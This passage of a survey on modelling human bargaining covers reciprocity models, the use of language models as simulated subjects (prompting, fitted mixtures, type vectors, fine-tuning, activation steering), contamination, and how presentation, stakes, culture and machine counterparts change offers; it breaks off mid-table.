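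High opening demands seem to have cost the uninformed players money. Each extra dollar in the first demand was associated with a chance of a deal about 5 percentage points lower (4.6 in the text, 5.5 in the table of estimates) and earnings 3.5 cents higher when there was a deal. An average uninformed player earned 1.49 dollars from a deal and got one 61 per cent of the time, so demanding a dollar more would lower expected earnings by five or six cents a round. This assumes that the demand caused the breakdowns. Stubborn people may both open high and refuse to move later, and a lower opening would not have helped them much.

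Camerer, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Using Machine Learning to Understand Bargaining Experiments*, repeated the study in Taiwan. The same features mattered, but adding the sum to them no longer improved the forecast significantly. They call the accuracy "only modest". They describe the new data as a sealed test of the old model, but they retrained the model on the Taiwanese sessions. Their result therefore shows that the procedure works in another population, but doesn't test whether weights learned in California would predict breakdowns in Taiwan.

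More than half of the deals in California came in the last two seconds, and researchers have seen such rushes in many other experiments. In *What Slips the Mind Stalls the Deal*, Wittbrodt (2025) offers a new theoretical explanation. A bargainer who has lost track of time may reasonably refuse a final offer, not realising that it is final. The other side knows this and concedes near the deadline to keep the talks from failing, so forgetfulness gives a bargainer power. The theory concerns a choice between two courses of action, with no money to divide. It cannot easily explain the rush in California, where the screen showed the time.

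### Rewarding kindness and punishing meanness

When the same two people bargain repeatedly, each can answer the other's past behaviour. The inequity-averse players of earlier sections care only about the final payoffs, so they would treat a generous partner and a greedy one alike. The economist Matthew Rabin proposed a theory in 1993 in which people want to help those who are kind to them and hurt those who are not. In the two-player version, player i's utility is

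U_i = π_i + f_j × (1 + f_i)

where π_i is the player's own payoff, f_i is i's kindness to j, and f_j is the kindness that i expects from j. To measure kindness, Rabin took what a player gives the other and subtracted a fair reference point, midway between the most and the least that the other could get from an efficient outcome. He then divided by the range of what the other could have received. If f_j is negative, i gains utility from being unkind in return.

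Suppose two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 40 cents if both cooperate and 10 cents if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 60 cents and the other gets nothing. Cooperating with a partner who cooperates has a kindness of 0.5, and defecting against one has a kindness of −0.5. A player who expects cooperation therefore gets a utility of 0.40 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.15 from cooperating and 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.85 from defecting, so the player cooperates. If the stakes were ten times as high, the utilities would be 4.75 and 6.25, and the player would defect.

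A fairness equilibrium is a pair of choices in which both players maximise this utility and have correct expectations. At the lower stakes, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both fairness equilibria. The theory explains why kindness and hostility can both be self-sustaining, but it does not predict which one two given players will reach.

Gal and Pfeffer, in *Modeling Reciprocal Behavior in Human Bilateral Negotiation* (2007), turned the idea into a model that can learn from data. Two people play a series of one-shot Colored Trails games, each on a new board, and take turns as proposer. Each player i has a running score called merit, which starts at zero and changes after every round:

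m_i ← m_i + (π_j − π_j(Nash)) / (π_j(max) − π_j(min))

Here π_j is the other player's gain in that round, π_j(Nash) is what the Nash bargaining offer would have given them, and the denominator is the range of gains they could have had. A player gains merit by leaving the other player better off than the Nash bargaining offer would have.

The utility of an offer is a weighted sum of four features:

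- the proposer's own gain
- the other player's gain
- the other player's gain multiplied by that player's merit, called retrospective benefit
- the gain the proposer expects from later rounds as a result of this offer, called prospective benefit

As in the earlier bid model, choices follow a softmax rule and each type of player has its own weights. Retrospective benefit makes generosity conditional because the weight on the other player's gain rises with that player's merit and can become negative. Prospective benefit is much harder to compute because future boards and offers are unknown. The researchers sampled a few possible games and offers and estimated the rest from how much each offer would change the proposer's merit. Looking eight rounds ahead took about four seconds.

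### Two rounds with numbers

Suppose Ann proposes first and Ben responds. Each could gain from −20 to 80 points, and the Nash bargaining offer would give them 40 each. Ann makes a kind offer that gives Ben 60 and herself 25, and Ben accepts. Her merit rises to (60 − 40)/100 = 0.20. If Ben had instead accepted a mean offer that gave him 10, her merit would have fallen to −0.30.

The formula gives an odd result for Ben. By accepting Ann's kind offer, he gives her 25 points, which is less than 40, so his merit falls by 0.15. Refusing would have lowered it by 0.40. Accepting a mean offer that gave Ann 70 points, however, would have raised it by 0.30. Rabin's measure is more sensible in this case. It compares the responder's answer only with the other answer available, so accepting the kind offer has a kindness of zero.

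In the second round, Ben is the proposer on a new board with the same range of gains and the same Nash bargaining offer. To keep the example short, he chooses between two offers. A tough one gives him 50 points and Ann 20, and a generous one gives him 35 and Ann 45. The tough offer would lower his merit by 0.20 and the generous one would raise it by 0.05. Suppose he expects every 0.1 of merit to be worth 4 points to him in later rounds. After Ann's kind offer, with invented weights, the utilities are:

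| Feature and weight | Tough offer | Generous offer |
|---|---|---|
| Ben's gain × 0.05 | 2.50 | 1.75 |
| Ann's gain × 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Ann's gain × her merit (0.20) × 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Expected future benefit (−8 or 2) × 0.05 | −0.40 | 0.10 |
| Total | 2.70 | 3.20 |

The probability of the generous offer is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.5)), or 62 per cent. The forecast changes if the model leaves out some of the features, or if Ann had been mean:

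| Features in the model | Generous offer after Ann was kind | After Ann was mean |
|---|---|---|
| The two gains only | 38% | 38% |
| Gains and retrospective benefit | 50% | 22% |
| Gains and prospective benefit | 50% | 50% |
| All four | 62% | 32% |

Looking back and looking ahead lead to the same forecast after a kind offer, so only Ben's answer to a mean offer can distinguish the two motives. They would therefore be hard to separate in a group of people who mostly treat one another well.

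### What the experiment found

Gal and Pfeffer collected 287 games, played in 54 series of four to ten rounds. In the raw data, a responder who received a good offer tended to make a good one in the next round (r² = 0.371). The researchers compared several models. Because players could choose among about fifty offers, the researchers checked how often the real offer was among the quarter that each model rated most likely, which would happen 25 per cent of the time by chance.

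| Model | Negative log likelihood | Offer in the top quarter | Responses predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights from one-shot games | 27.17 | 42% | 68% |
| The two gains only | 26.5 | 46% | 66% |
| Gains and retrospective benefit | 24.3 | 42% | 72% |
| Gains and prospective benefit | 24.3 | 51% | 70% |
| All four features | 24.4 | 50% | 66% |
| Nash bargaining offer | – | 42% | 52% |
| Fairness equilibrium | – | 38% | 42% |

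The fairness equilibrium predicted responses worse than a coin toss would. Weights from one-shot games also predicted relatively poorly, and Gal and Pfeffer conclude that a model of one-shot play cannot simply be reused when the same people play each other again. Differences between the boards may also have contributed.

Models that look back and models that look ahead score equally well on likelihood, and both score better than models that do neither. Only looking ahead helps on the top-quarter measure, where adding retrospective benefit to the two gains lowers the score from 46 to 42 per cent. The learned models predicted between 66 and 72 per cent of responses, with no clear pattern. The paper does not report how often people accepted, so always guessing "yes" might have done as well. Gal and Pfeffer conclude that prospective reasoning matters more than retrospective reasoning and that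 there is no evidence that people use both at once.

Looking ahead might plausibly predict offers better because players swapped roles every round, so a proposer was about to depend on the other player's next offer. Merit may also be a poor measure of kindness because of how it scores a responder who accepts a generous offer, so a good measure of past behaviour might have predicted offers better than merit did.

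A more basic problem with the comparison is that the better score for prospective benefit may include some of the effect of retrospective benefit. As the formulas are written, an offer affects later rounds only through merit, and merit affects behaviour only through retrospective benefit. If nobody rewards merit, every offer leads to the same expected future, and prospective benefit cancels out of the softmax rule. A model with prospective benefit alone should then make the same predictions as a model with neither benefit. Its predictions differed, so the researchers must have assumed that somebody rewards past kindness when they calculated expected future value, but they do not say how.

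Ten people are also too few to settle the question. Even if all 287 games counted towards the score, the difference between 50 and 46 per cent is about 11 offers, and between 51 and 50 it is about three. The standard error of each percentage would be about 3 points if the offers were independent, and it is surely larger because each person played in an average of 57 games. Ten people can form only 45 different pairs, so at least nine of the 54 series were between people who had already played each other, yet the model starts everyone's merit at zero. Gal and Pfeffer describe their results as significant at the 95 per cent level but don't state which differences they tested.

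The paper gives no baseline for its likelihoods. Guessing at random among fifty offers and tossing a coin for the response would give each round a probability of one in a hundred, or a negative log likelihood of about 24.5 over an average series of 5.3 rounds. If the published figures are averages per series, which the paper does not state, the best models did no better than this. They could still rank offers better than chance, as the top-quarter scores suggest, while giving poor probabilities.

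A larger experiment could separate the two motives by announcing the last round. In that round, players have no later rounds to influence, so any remaining response to past kindness must be repayment. The correlation in the raw data can't separate the motives because both would produce it. It could also arise if players got better at finding good trades with practice.

### Social value orientation with a memory

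Another line of work starts from the angle of social value orientation, which psychologists measure in one-shot choices and treat as stable. In repeated games, a cooperative player may turn hostile after a few bad rounds. Cheng, Zuckerman and colleagues, in *Predicting Agents' Behavior by Measuring their Social Preferences* (2014), therefore measured a player's angle again after a number of rounds with each of 19 artificial partners, which had no memory and each had a different fixed angle. The 19 resulting angles form the player's behavioural signature. A player who is friendly to friendly partners and hostile to hostile ones has a very different signature from one who is friendly to everybody, even if both start with the same angle. Cheng's doctoral dissertation, *Agent Modeling in Stochastic Repeated Games* (2014), develops the idea.

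The test used 71 programs that students in the United States and Israel had written for class tournaments. Each pair of programs played 100 rounds, with new random payoffs in every round. The researchers used the signatures to predict each program's average payoff against every other. Predictions from the starting angles alone had a mean squared error of 0.284, or a typical error of about 0.53 on an average payoff of about 5.5. Measuring the angles after some rounds of play reduced the error, which levelled off after about 20 rounds.

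An average over 100 rounds is much easier to predict than the next move, so an error of a tenth is less impressive than it looks. Cheng and colleagues compare their error with the size of the average payoff. They don't compare it with the error from predicting that average for every pair, so it is unclear how much the angles contributed. Students' programs also follow fixed rules, and a researcher can run them against 19 partners as often as needed. A person would have to play 20 rounds with each partner, or 380 rounds in all, before the first prediction, and would probably behave differently by the end.

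## Using language models to predict human offers and responses

The models described so far learn from people who played the same game or a very similar one, and researchers have to write the features for each game by hand. An acceptance model fitted to Colored Trails cannot predict behavior in a rent negotiation until researchers redefine its inputs and collect new responses. A language model, trained on a vast amount of text to predict the next word, can immediately generate answers about an unfamiliar game from a description of its rules. Researchers use these answers to predict what people would do, and call a language model used this way a simulated subject.

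### Plain prompts and described personalities

The simplest method is to give the model the same instructions that a human participant would get. *General Social Agents* (Manning and Horton, 2026) tested this with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, in a game that Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein published in 2012. Two players each ask for 11 to 20 shekels and get what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more. GPT-4o asked for 19 shekels in 87 per cent of 1,000 games. Among 108 students, 12 per cent asked for 19, while 62 per cent asked for 17 or 18.

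The model chose its words partly at random, but its repeated answers varied like those of one slightly erratic person, not like those of many people with different preferences and beliefs. GPT-4.1 also showed little variety in the ten game roles that Jackson and colleagues studied, with most choices falling on one or two values unless the prompt described a personality. A plain prompt might still get the average roughly right, but a negotiator needs to know how many responders would refuse an offer, which a single typical answer doesn't show.

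More reasoning does not necessarily make a model better at predicting people. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) found that models which reason before answering come closer to maximising expected value. When Qwen3-4B, a small open model, chose between a sure sum and a gamble, it switched abruptly to the gamble at the point where the gamble became worth more on average. People are less consistent, so a model that reasons well can predict their choices poorly.

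A prompt can also tell a model what kind of player to be. In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) told models to be greedy, fair or selfless in 2,700 ultimatum games over ten dollars. A refusal led to a new offer, for up to five rounds. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.1 8B and a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1. Some answered directly, some reasoned step by step, and others used theory of mind, which here meant reasoning about their own beliefs, desires and intentions, the other player's, or both.

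They compared the agents with "human norms", which are ranges they set themselves from earlier literature. Under these norms, a greedy proposer should keep at least 70 per cent, a fair one 50 per cent and a selfless one at most 30 per cent. Agents told to be greedy settled for 60 to 64 per cent on average, which counts as a deviation from the norm. But that is roughly what ordinary people ask for, since the average human proposer tried to keep about 60 per cent in the experiments that Oosterbeek and colleagues pooled.

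Compared with general step-by-step reasoning, reasoning about the other player brought opening proposals 16 cents closer to the norms, and answering with no reasoning brought them 14 cents closer. The differences were larger for accepted offers, which were 51 cents closer to the norms with reasoning about both players than with no reasoning. Most effects of the reasoning method did not hold up when Yadav and colleagues accounted for the simulated games not being independent. The study helps show whether an agent acts according to its description, but it does not predict the average, the spread or any individual's choice in a human sample.

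### Fitting a mixture of prompted agents

Manning and Horton use human data to decide how common each kind of agent should be. Their method resembles the acceptance model with several types of responder, except that a prompted language model replaces each type's utility function. They choose the weights w to minimise

d(P, Σ_θ w_θ × P_θ), where every w_θ ≥ 0 and Σ_θ w_θ = 1

Here P is the distribution of human choices, P_θ is the distribution the model produces under prompt θ, and d measures the distance between two distributions. For the money-request game they took these steps:

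1. They wrote ten prompts, most of them based on level-k reasoning. One told the model that it varies between thinking one, two and three steps ahead.
2. They ran GPT-4o 100 times under each prompt.
3. They found the weights that brought the mixture closest to the choices of the 108 students.
4. They kept those weights and tested the mixture on two variants of the game that other students had played.

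The prompt for one to three steps got 47 per cent of the weight, one for zero to five steps got 34 per cent, and one for choosing low numbers at random got 11 per cent. The researchers measured the fit by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as the model gives less probability to what people choose:

| Game | Plain GPT-4o | Fitted mixture |
|---|---|---|
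| Original, used for fitting | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| First variant | 0.93 | 0.15 |
| Second variant | 0.95 | 0.28 |

The last step is essential because a mixture of enough different agents can match almost any distribution after the fact. Ten agents, each told to always pick a different number from 11 to 20, fitted the original game perfectly but did worse than plain GPT-4o on both variants. A mixture of historical figures, with 89 per cent of the weight on Julius Caesar, did not fit even the original game well.

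The money-request game is mostly about beliefs. To study social preferences, Manning and Horton used games that Charness and Rabin published in 2002. Instead of choosing among fixed descriptions for the prompt, they gave each agent three scores from 1 to 10, for concern about the total payoff, self-interest and inequity aversion. They searched over 20 sets of three agents and selected the set with scores (7, 10, 10), (3, 1, 3) and (1, 10, 2). In the six dictator games used for fitting, the average error in the predicted share of people choosing an option fell from 42 to 20 percentage points.

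The agents then played 20 two-stage games that the search had not used. The error fell from 52 points to 17 for the first player and from 29 to 15 for the second. The agents' error never exceeded 50 points in any game, but neither would the error from predicting an even split every time. In a further preregistered experiment, 494 people played new three-player allocation games, and the fitted agents again predicted their choices substantially better than plain GPT-4o did.

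The largest test returned to the money-request game. Manning and Horton varied its rules to define 883,320 games, drew 1,500 at random and had about three people play each one. They used the ten-prompt mixture without refitting it. On average, it gave the choices people made 1.54 times as much probability as plain GPT-4o did, 1.48 times as much as a cognitive hierarchy model and 1.38 times as much as a Nash equilibrium. (They mixed 20 per cent random choice into the forecasts, except for the cognitive hierarchy model, which already includes random players.)

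The ratio was only 1.22 against a blind guess that treats every option as equally likely, so the other three forecasts all did worse than guessing. The equilibrium gave human choices about 0.9 times as much probability as the guess did, and the cognitive hierarchy model and plain GPT-4o each gave them about 0.8 times as much. The cognitive hierarchy model might have done better with a parameter fitted to these games instead of one taken from the literature.

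The mixture looks better when judged by its top-ranked options. Its first choice was right 24 per cent of the time, and one of its top three was right 53 per cent of the time, compared with about 9 and 26 per cent for random guesses. The mixture seems to rank the options well but to put too much probability on the top ones. A negotiator that relied on those probabilities would need to correct them first.

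### Type vectors

A mixture describes a population. Jackson and colleagues also tried to describe individuals, using a list of trait scores that they call a type vector. The prompt might give the model an altruism of 2 out of 5 and a risk aversion of 4 out of 5, followed by the rules of a game. Their other traits were fairness, trust and strategic sophistication, so there are 5^5 = 3,125 possible types with all five. GPT-4.1 made ten choices as each type in each game role. To forecast what a person would do in a role, the researchers

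1. took the person's choices in at least four other roles,
2. found the type whose choices were closest to them, and
3. used the median of that type's ten choices in the new role as the forecast.

They tried this on 1,734 people. The benchmark was the gradient-boosted trees described earlier, which had the advantage of training on other people's choices in the role they were predicting. For the ultimatum game over 100 dollars, the published ratios correspond to these average errors:

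| Forecast | Error in the proposer's offer (dollars) | Error in the responder's lowest acceptable offer (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-boosted trees | 11 | 12 |
| Four traits (all but risk aversion) | 14 | 15 |
| Strategic sophistication only | 17 | 22 |
| Another person's choice, picked at random | 19 | 21 |
| Random number | 28 | 30 |

Strategic sophistication was the single trait that predicted best across all ten roles, but for responders it did worse than copying a random person. The researchers chose the trait combinations based on their errors in these same tests, so the results are somewhat optimistic.

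By the same bell-curve estimate as before, always guessing the median would miss by about 13 dollars for proposers and 15 for responders. The four-trait forecast is no better than that, so it may not capture differences between individuals. The type vector would still have an advantage in a game that people have not yet played because, unlike the median, it doesn't require data from that game.

Jackson and colleagues also fitted mixtures of types to the whole distribution of choices in each role. Types that varied in risk aversion, strategic sophistication and trust reproduced most of the ten distributions. Neither altruism nor fairness is among these traits, which is odd because economists often use both to explain these games. However, the fit proves little, because the researchers fitted the weights separately for each role with 125 types to choose from, and even a mixture of agents that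 each always pick one number can match a distribution. Adding a placebo trait to the prompt, such as fondness for the smell of old books, also matched individuals better than giving no traits, although economic traits did better still.

The researchers repeated the single-trait prompts on DeepSeek V4 Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna and Terra), with reasoning switched off. The traits' effects in these models correlated with their effects in GPT-4.1 at 0.83 to 0.88. Newer models therefore interpret the trait names similarly, but the comparison does not test how well they predict people.

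### Fine-tuning on human choices

Unlike prompting, fine-tuning changes the model by training it further on new examples, here records of what people chose. The best-known example is Centaur, which Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025. They wrote out 160 psychological experiments as text, including about ten million choices by more than 60,000 people, and trained Llama 3.1 70B to predict the choices. Training adjusted only a small set of added weights and left the original ones fixed.

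Centaur takes as input the instructions and everything a participant has done so far, then gives a probability for each possible next choice, so it can predict individuals who have a history. It predicted the choices of participants excluded from its training data better than the original Llama model did, and better than specialised cognitive models did in nearly every experiment. This is only indirect evidence about bargaining, because most of the experiments concerned learning, memory and individual decisions, and Binz and colleagues still planned to add economic games, among other subjects.

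Critics questioned whether good predictions make Centaur a model of the mind. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues pointed out that it could recall 256 digits in a test of short-term memory, whereas people recall about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding removed the instructions from some tasks, or replaced them with an instruction to always give the same answer, and found that Centaur often still predicted the choices people had made under the original instructions. It may have relied on patterns in the earlier choices, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate. Liu and Ding's finding matters more for negotiation, because a model that doesn't use the instructions will fail to predict the effect of a new deadline or a higher fallback score.

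### Changing the model's activations

As a language model reads a prompt, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and researchers can alter these directly. Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, did so with Llama 3.3 70B as the responder in an ultimatum game over 100 tokens:

1. They presented offers of different sizes and recorded the model's answers, along with its activations h at layer 48 of 80.
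2. They trained a probe, which is a logistic regression that predicts from the activations whether the model will accept. The probe's weights w point in a direction associated with acceptance.
3. They pushed the activations along that direction while the model answered: h′ = h + λ × w/‖w‖.
4. They searched for the value of λ that put the model's acceptance threshold, the offer it accepts half the time, at a chosen target.

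Without intervention, the threshold was about 30 tokens. Steering moved it to targets between 30 and 60. A prompt describing an altruistic person lowered it to 10, and six worked examples set it anywhere from 40 to 10, depending on how many showed an acceptance. Prompting therefore gave about as much control as steering in this game. Steering had a clearer advantage when the model chose between a sure sum and a gamble. Worked examples hardly made the model more willing to gamble, while steering set the point at which it switched between the two options to within about two tokens of the target.

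Thresholds of 10, 30 and 40 tokens correspond to α values of 0.125, 0.75 and 2 in Fehr and Schmidt's function. No α gives a threshold of 60, because a responder with that threshold would turn down an even split. Steering can produce responders that don't fit the theory, and nothing in the method keeps their behavior close to that of real people.

It is also unclear what the direction represents. Fan and colleagues call it altruism, but a selfish responder would accept every positive offer too. Because the model accepted large offers and refused small ones, the probe could have learned to detect offer size. The average probe score also rose with the target threshold, although a responder with a higher threshold accepts less often and should score lower.

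Tak and colleagues compared two ways of inducing emotions in language models, mainly Qwen3-4B: prompting the model and changing its activations. Sadness and disgust made the model refuse more unfair offers, and sadness made it give more in a dictator game, as earlier studies had found in people. Across the tasks, prompts often had extreme effects. For example, a model prompted to feel fear almost never gambled, whatever the odds. Changing the activations had more gradual effects, but they were smaller and less reliable.

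The two studies show how to make a simulated responder more or less demanding. Neither fitted the strength of its intervention to human bargaining data, so they do not yet forecast how many people will refuse an offer.

### Experiments the model may have read about

A language model's training data may include descriptions of the experiment that researchers ask it to predict, a problem known as contamination. Many papers and textbooks describe the ultimatum game, so a model that offers 40 per cent may be repeating a published result. Its success would then be weak evidence of how well it would do in a new game.

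Most of the tests above have this weakness. Yadav and colleagues, Fan and colleagues, and Tak and colleagues all used the standard ultimatum game or a close variant. Jackson and colleagues left out a person's choice in one role when they estimated that person's type, but they do not claim that the game was missing from GPT-4.1's training text. Binz and colleagues kept some participants out of Centaur's fine-tuning, but the original Llama model could have been trained on text about the published experiments.

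GPT-4o predicted human play poorly in the money-request game, choosing 19 nearly every time, even though its training data probably included descriptions of the game. Contamination can still help less directly, because a prompt that describes a fair player may lead the model to reproduce what the literature says about fair players in that game. The researchers' own knowledge can have a similar effect. Manning and Horton wrote their prompts knowing that Arad and Rubinstein had found mostly zero to three steps of reasoning, a conclusion based partly on the two variants later used for validation.

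The test with 1,500 games largely avoids the problem. Manning and Horton had fixed their prompts and weights months before they defined the games, and nearly all of the games were new. For each game s, they compared two forecasts A and B by the average of

log P_A(y | s) − log P_B(y | s)

over the choices y that people made, and then averaged the result over games. Because they drew the games at random, this estimates the difference for the whole list of 883,320. A few people per game are enough, since the precision depends mainly on the number of games. The guarantee applies only to games on the list, however, and in all of them two players pick numbers at the same time. It does not extend to making or answering offers.

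### Comparison with fitted utility models

The methods differ in how much human data they need and in what they predict:

| Method | Human data used for fitting | What it predicts | Could the model have read about the test games? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance model of Gal and colleagues | 192 responses | Chance that a responder accepts each offer | Not applicable |
| Prompted beliefs (Yadav and colleagues), six models | None | Nothing about a particular human sample | Yes |
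| Fitted mixture (Manning and Horton), GPT-4o | 108 choices in the money-request game | Distribution of choices | Unlikely for the 1,500 new games |
| Type vectors (Jackson and colleagues), GPT-4.1 | At least four choices per person | Individual choices and distributions | Yes |
| Centaur, Llama 3.1 70B | About ten million choices | An individual's next choice | Possibly |
| Steering (Fan and colleagues), Llama 3.3 70B | None | Nothing about people yet | Yes |

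If a couple of hundred responses to the game are available, a fitted utility model is probably the better choice, although none of these studies compares a language model with a utility function fitted to the same bargaining data. In the nearest comparison, gradient-boosted trees that had data from the game predicted both proposers and responders in the ultimatum game better than type vectors did.

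A language model is more useful when the game is new. A utility function can be applied to new payoffs, but it has no input for a friendly message or a change in the order of play. A language model can read a description of both. Theory still seems to matter. Prompts based on level-k reasoning carried over to new games, while arbitrary prompts did not. Similarly, the utility functions of Fehr and colleagues predicted new choices far better than trees that used no theory. The answer in all of these bargaining tests was a single number or a choice between two options, so it is unknown how far the results extend to Colored Trails, where a player bids by choosing among thirty or more deals that differ in what each player gets.

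Utility models are also easier to inspect. A β of 0.5 specifies a definite trade-off between the two players' payoffs, whereas a fairness score of 4 out of 5 doesn't, and changing that score may alter several things inside the language model at once. One of Manning and Horton's agents gives the highest priority to both its own payoff and fairness, so we have to run it to find out how it trades one against the other.

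Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder, a second network, to break the activations down into features described in words. Fan and colleagues found that when Llama 3.3 played the ultimatum game, the most active features concerned payoffs, cooperation and the language of offers. When it chose between a sure sum and a gamble, the most active features also included one for explaining why an unethical request must be refused. Such a list shows which ideas are active, but not how much each contributes to the answer.

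Testing the model's behaviour is more informative. A researcher can present every possible offer to a simulated responder, record how often it accepts each one, and fit a utility function to the acceptance rates. In a new game, a negotiator could start with the fitted weights and correct them as real people respond. None of these studies has tried this in bargaining, and the weights would need quick correction if the simulated responders varied as little as the unprompted models did.

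## How behaviour changes with presentation, stakes and an AI counterpart

Weights fitted to real people's choices may also need correcting when the setting changes. One person's weights carry over poorly from one game to another, and weights from one-shot games did relatively badly at predicting repeated play. Smaller changes within the same game may also affect how people bargain, such as how a screen displays the payoffs, how much money is at stake and whether people think they are dealing with a person or a program.

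### The same deals on a board and in a table

Gal and colleagues (2010) tested the effect of presentation with 32 people. Half played one-shot Colored Trails on the board. The other half saw only a table of possible deals, with no board, chips or goals. Each cell showed both players' scores under one deal, and proposers made an offer by choosing a cell. Every board round had a matching table round with the same payoffs, and all participants earned money according to their own scores.

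| | Board | Table | Equilibrium offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer's average gain, all offers | 82.3 | 98.0 | 100.2 |
| Responder's average gain, all offers | 47.6 | 36.0 | 37.2 |
| Proposer's average gain, accepted offers | 79.5 | 85.6 | – |
| Responder's average gain, accepted offers | 56.4 | 40.7 | – |
| Number of equilibrium offers | 13 | 57 | – |

Proposers on the board asked for about 16 points less than proposers with the table, and gave responders about 12 points more. Both differences were statistically significant. Offers with the table were close to the equilibrium and did not differ significantly from it.

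This is unusual, because people in ultimatum games rarely make the equilibrium offer. Gal and colleagues suggest that the fallback scores made proposers less afraid of a refusal. The equilibrium offers were also not very stingy, since they gave responders 37 points on average. Neither explanation accounts for the difference between the board and the table, because the payoffs and fallback scores were the same in both.

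Accepted deals were worth more to the pair on the board (135.9 points against 126.3), though the difference was significant only at the 10 per cent level. Gal and colleagues take this as a sign that helpfulness on the board benefited the participants overall. But when all offers are counted, accepted or not, they were worth slightly more with the table (134.0 points against 129.9). The board's advantage therefore depends on which offers responders refused rather than on proposers finding better deals.

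The researchers considered two other explanations for the difference in offers. One is that proposers with the table could see every payoff, while proposers on the board had to work them out. To test this, they ran the board game again with a panel that displayed both players' payoffs. They report no significant difference from the original board game, but the statistics they print (t(29) = 2.34, p < 0.05) indicate a significant one. Either the statistics or the conclusion is wrong, so the experiment does not rule out this explanation.

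The other explanation is that the board demands more mental effort than the table. People using the board had a software panel that suggested paths to the goal for any set of chips, and people using the table could sort the deals by either player's payoff. Gal and colleagues argue that these aids reduced the effect of complexity, but they did not vary the difficulty to check. The aids were also not equivalent, because sorting the table by one's own payoff puts the greediest deals together at one end, whereas the panel leaves the player to think of a trade.

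Difficulty alone could produce the observed pattern. A proposer who fails to find the equilibrium offer gets less, and the responder often gets more as a result. People also missed good trades in the revelation games that Peled and colleagues studied.

Gal and colleagues conclude that the task itself best explains the difference, and that people are more helpful when they can see goals and resources. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. A bid model fitted to choices from the table would predict too many greedy offers on the board whichever explanation is right, but the explanation affects how offers will change later. If people make generous offers because they cannot find the greedy ones, practice or better software will make them greedier, whereas their offers should change less if the board makes them more helpful.

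### Friendship, stakes and culture

Most of the experiments so far paired anonymous strangers. Marzo, Gal and colleagues (2004), in *Social Preferences in Relational Contexts*, had friends and strangers play Colored Trails, and varied which of the two players needed help to reach the goal. Friends played differently from strangers, and which player needed help affected only some outcomes.

*Directed Altruism and Enforced Reciprocity in Social Networks* (Leider, Möbius and colleagues, 2009), a larger study, measured how friendship affects giving, though not bargaining, through online experiments in real social networks. People gave friends 52 per cent more than random strangers. The prospect of future interaction raised giving by a further 24 per cent when a gift increased the total payoff. If these results carry over to bargaining, a model trained on strangers would underestimate what friends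 offer each other. A single correction for friendship would not be enough, because part of the extra generosity depends on whether the two people expect to deal with each other again.

Maroo and Vemuri (2026), in *When Are Social Ties Associated with Strategic Behavior?*, conclude that social ties such as friendship matter when people have to consider how a particular partner will hold them to account, but not when shared norms or institutional rules mainly determine what they do.

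People reject fewer offers when the stakes are higher. The effect that Oosterbeek and colleagues estimated from pooled experiments is small over the range of most laboratory stakes. If the estimate held over a wider range, a thousandfold increase in the sum would have the same effect as raising the offered share by about 18 percentage points. In an experiment published in 2011, Steffen Andersen and colleagues varied the stakes that much, having villagers in north-east India play ultimatum games over sums from 20 to 20,000 rupees. The design produced many low offers, and rejection rates approached zero at the highest stakes.

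The models in earlier sections handle changes in stakes badly. In Fehr and Schmidt's function, a responder with an α of 1 who is offered three dollars out of ten gets a utility of 3 − 4 = −1 from accepting. With a softmax weight of 1 per dollar, the chance of acceptance is 27 per cent. If the offer is thirty dollars out of a hundred, the utility is −10 and the chance of acceptance is practically zero. The model therefore predicts that higher stakes make this responder more likely to refuse, but people actually become less likely to. The acceptance model for Colored Trails takes points as inputs, so it would predict no change if each point were worth a dollar instead of a cent.

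High-stakes experiments are expensive, and language models are not yet a reliable substitute for them. In *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) tested ten language models with the design used by Andersen and colleagues. Only five offered more in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game, as a proposer who accounts for the risk of refusal should. Four were consistently more generous than people.

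Offers and refusals also vary between cultures. In 2001 Joseph Henrich and colleagues reported ultimatum games from 15 small-scale societies, where average offers ranged from 26 to 58 per cent. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, proposers often offered more than half and responders often refused, perhaps because accepting a large gift there creates an obligation to repay it. Fehr and Schmidt's function cannot produce such refusals, because with a β below 1, a responder who gets more than half always prefers accepting to getting nothing.

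Oosterbeek and colleagues pooled more conventional samples and found that responders' behaviour differed between regions but proposers' did not. An agent that makes offers in a new country may therefore first need to relearn its model of which offers people accept.

### Offers to and from a machine

Gal and colleagues led the ten people who tested the learned agent in 2004 to assume that every partner was human, because they expected people to behave differently if they knew they were playing against programs. According to the 2010 article, this also kept the conditions the same as in the games that supplied the training data, and Harvard's ethics committee approved it.

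Responders believed that every proposer was a person, which made the comparison between proposers fair. It also means the results apply only to an agent that people take for a person. The results are most doubtful for the agent's requests for favours, because responders who agreed to them might have refused if they had known they were helping a program.

Later research supports the expectation that people behave differently towards machines. *The art of compensation* cites a review of more than 90 experiments with computerised players, which concludes that people become more selfish towards such players and try to exploit them.

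Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, measured the effect with ChatGPT. In their main experiment, 2,905 people played five games in which ChatGPT sometimes made the decision for one of the two players. That player still received the payoff, so a real person gained or lost from every decision. The averages were:

| Decision | Towards a person | Towards ChatGPT |
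|---|---|---|
| Offer in the ultimatum game | 4.81 | 4.53 |
| Lowest offer accepted in the ultimatum game | 4.12 | 4.17 |
| Trusted the other player in a trust game | 74% | 62% |
| Cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 49% |

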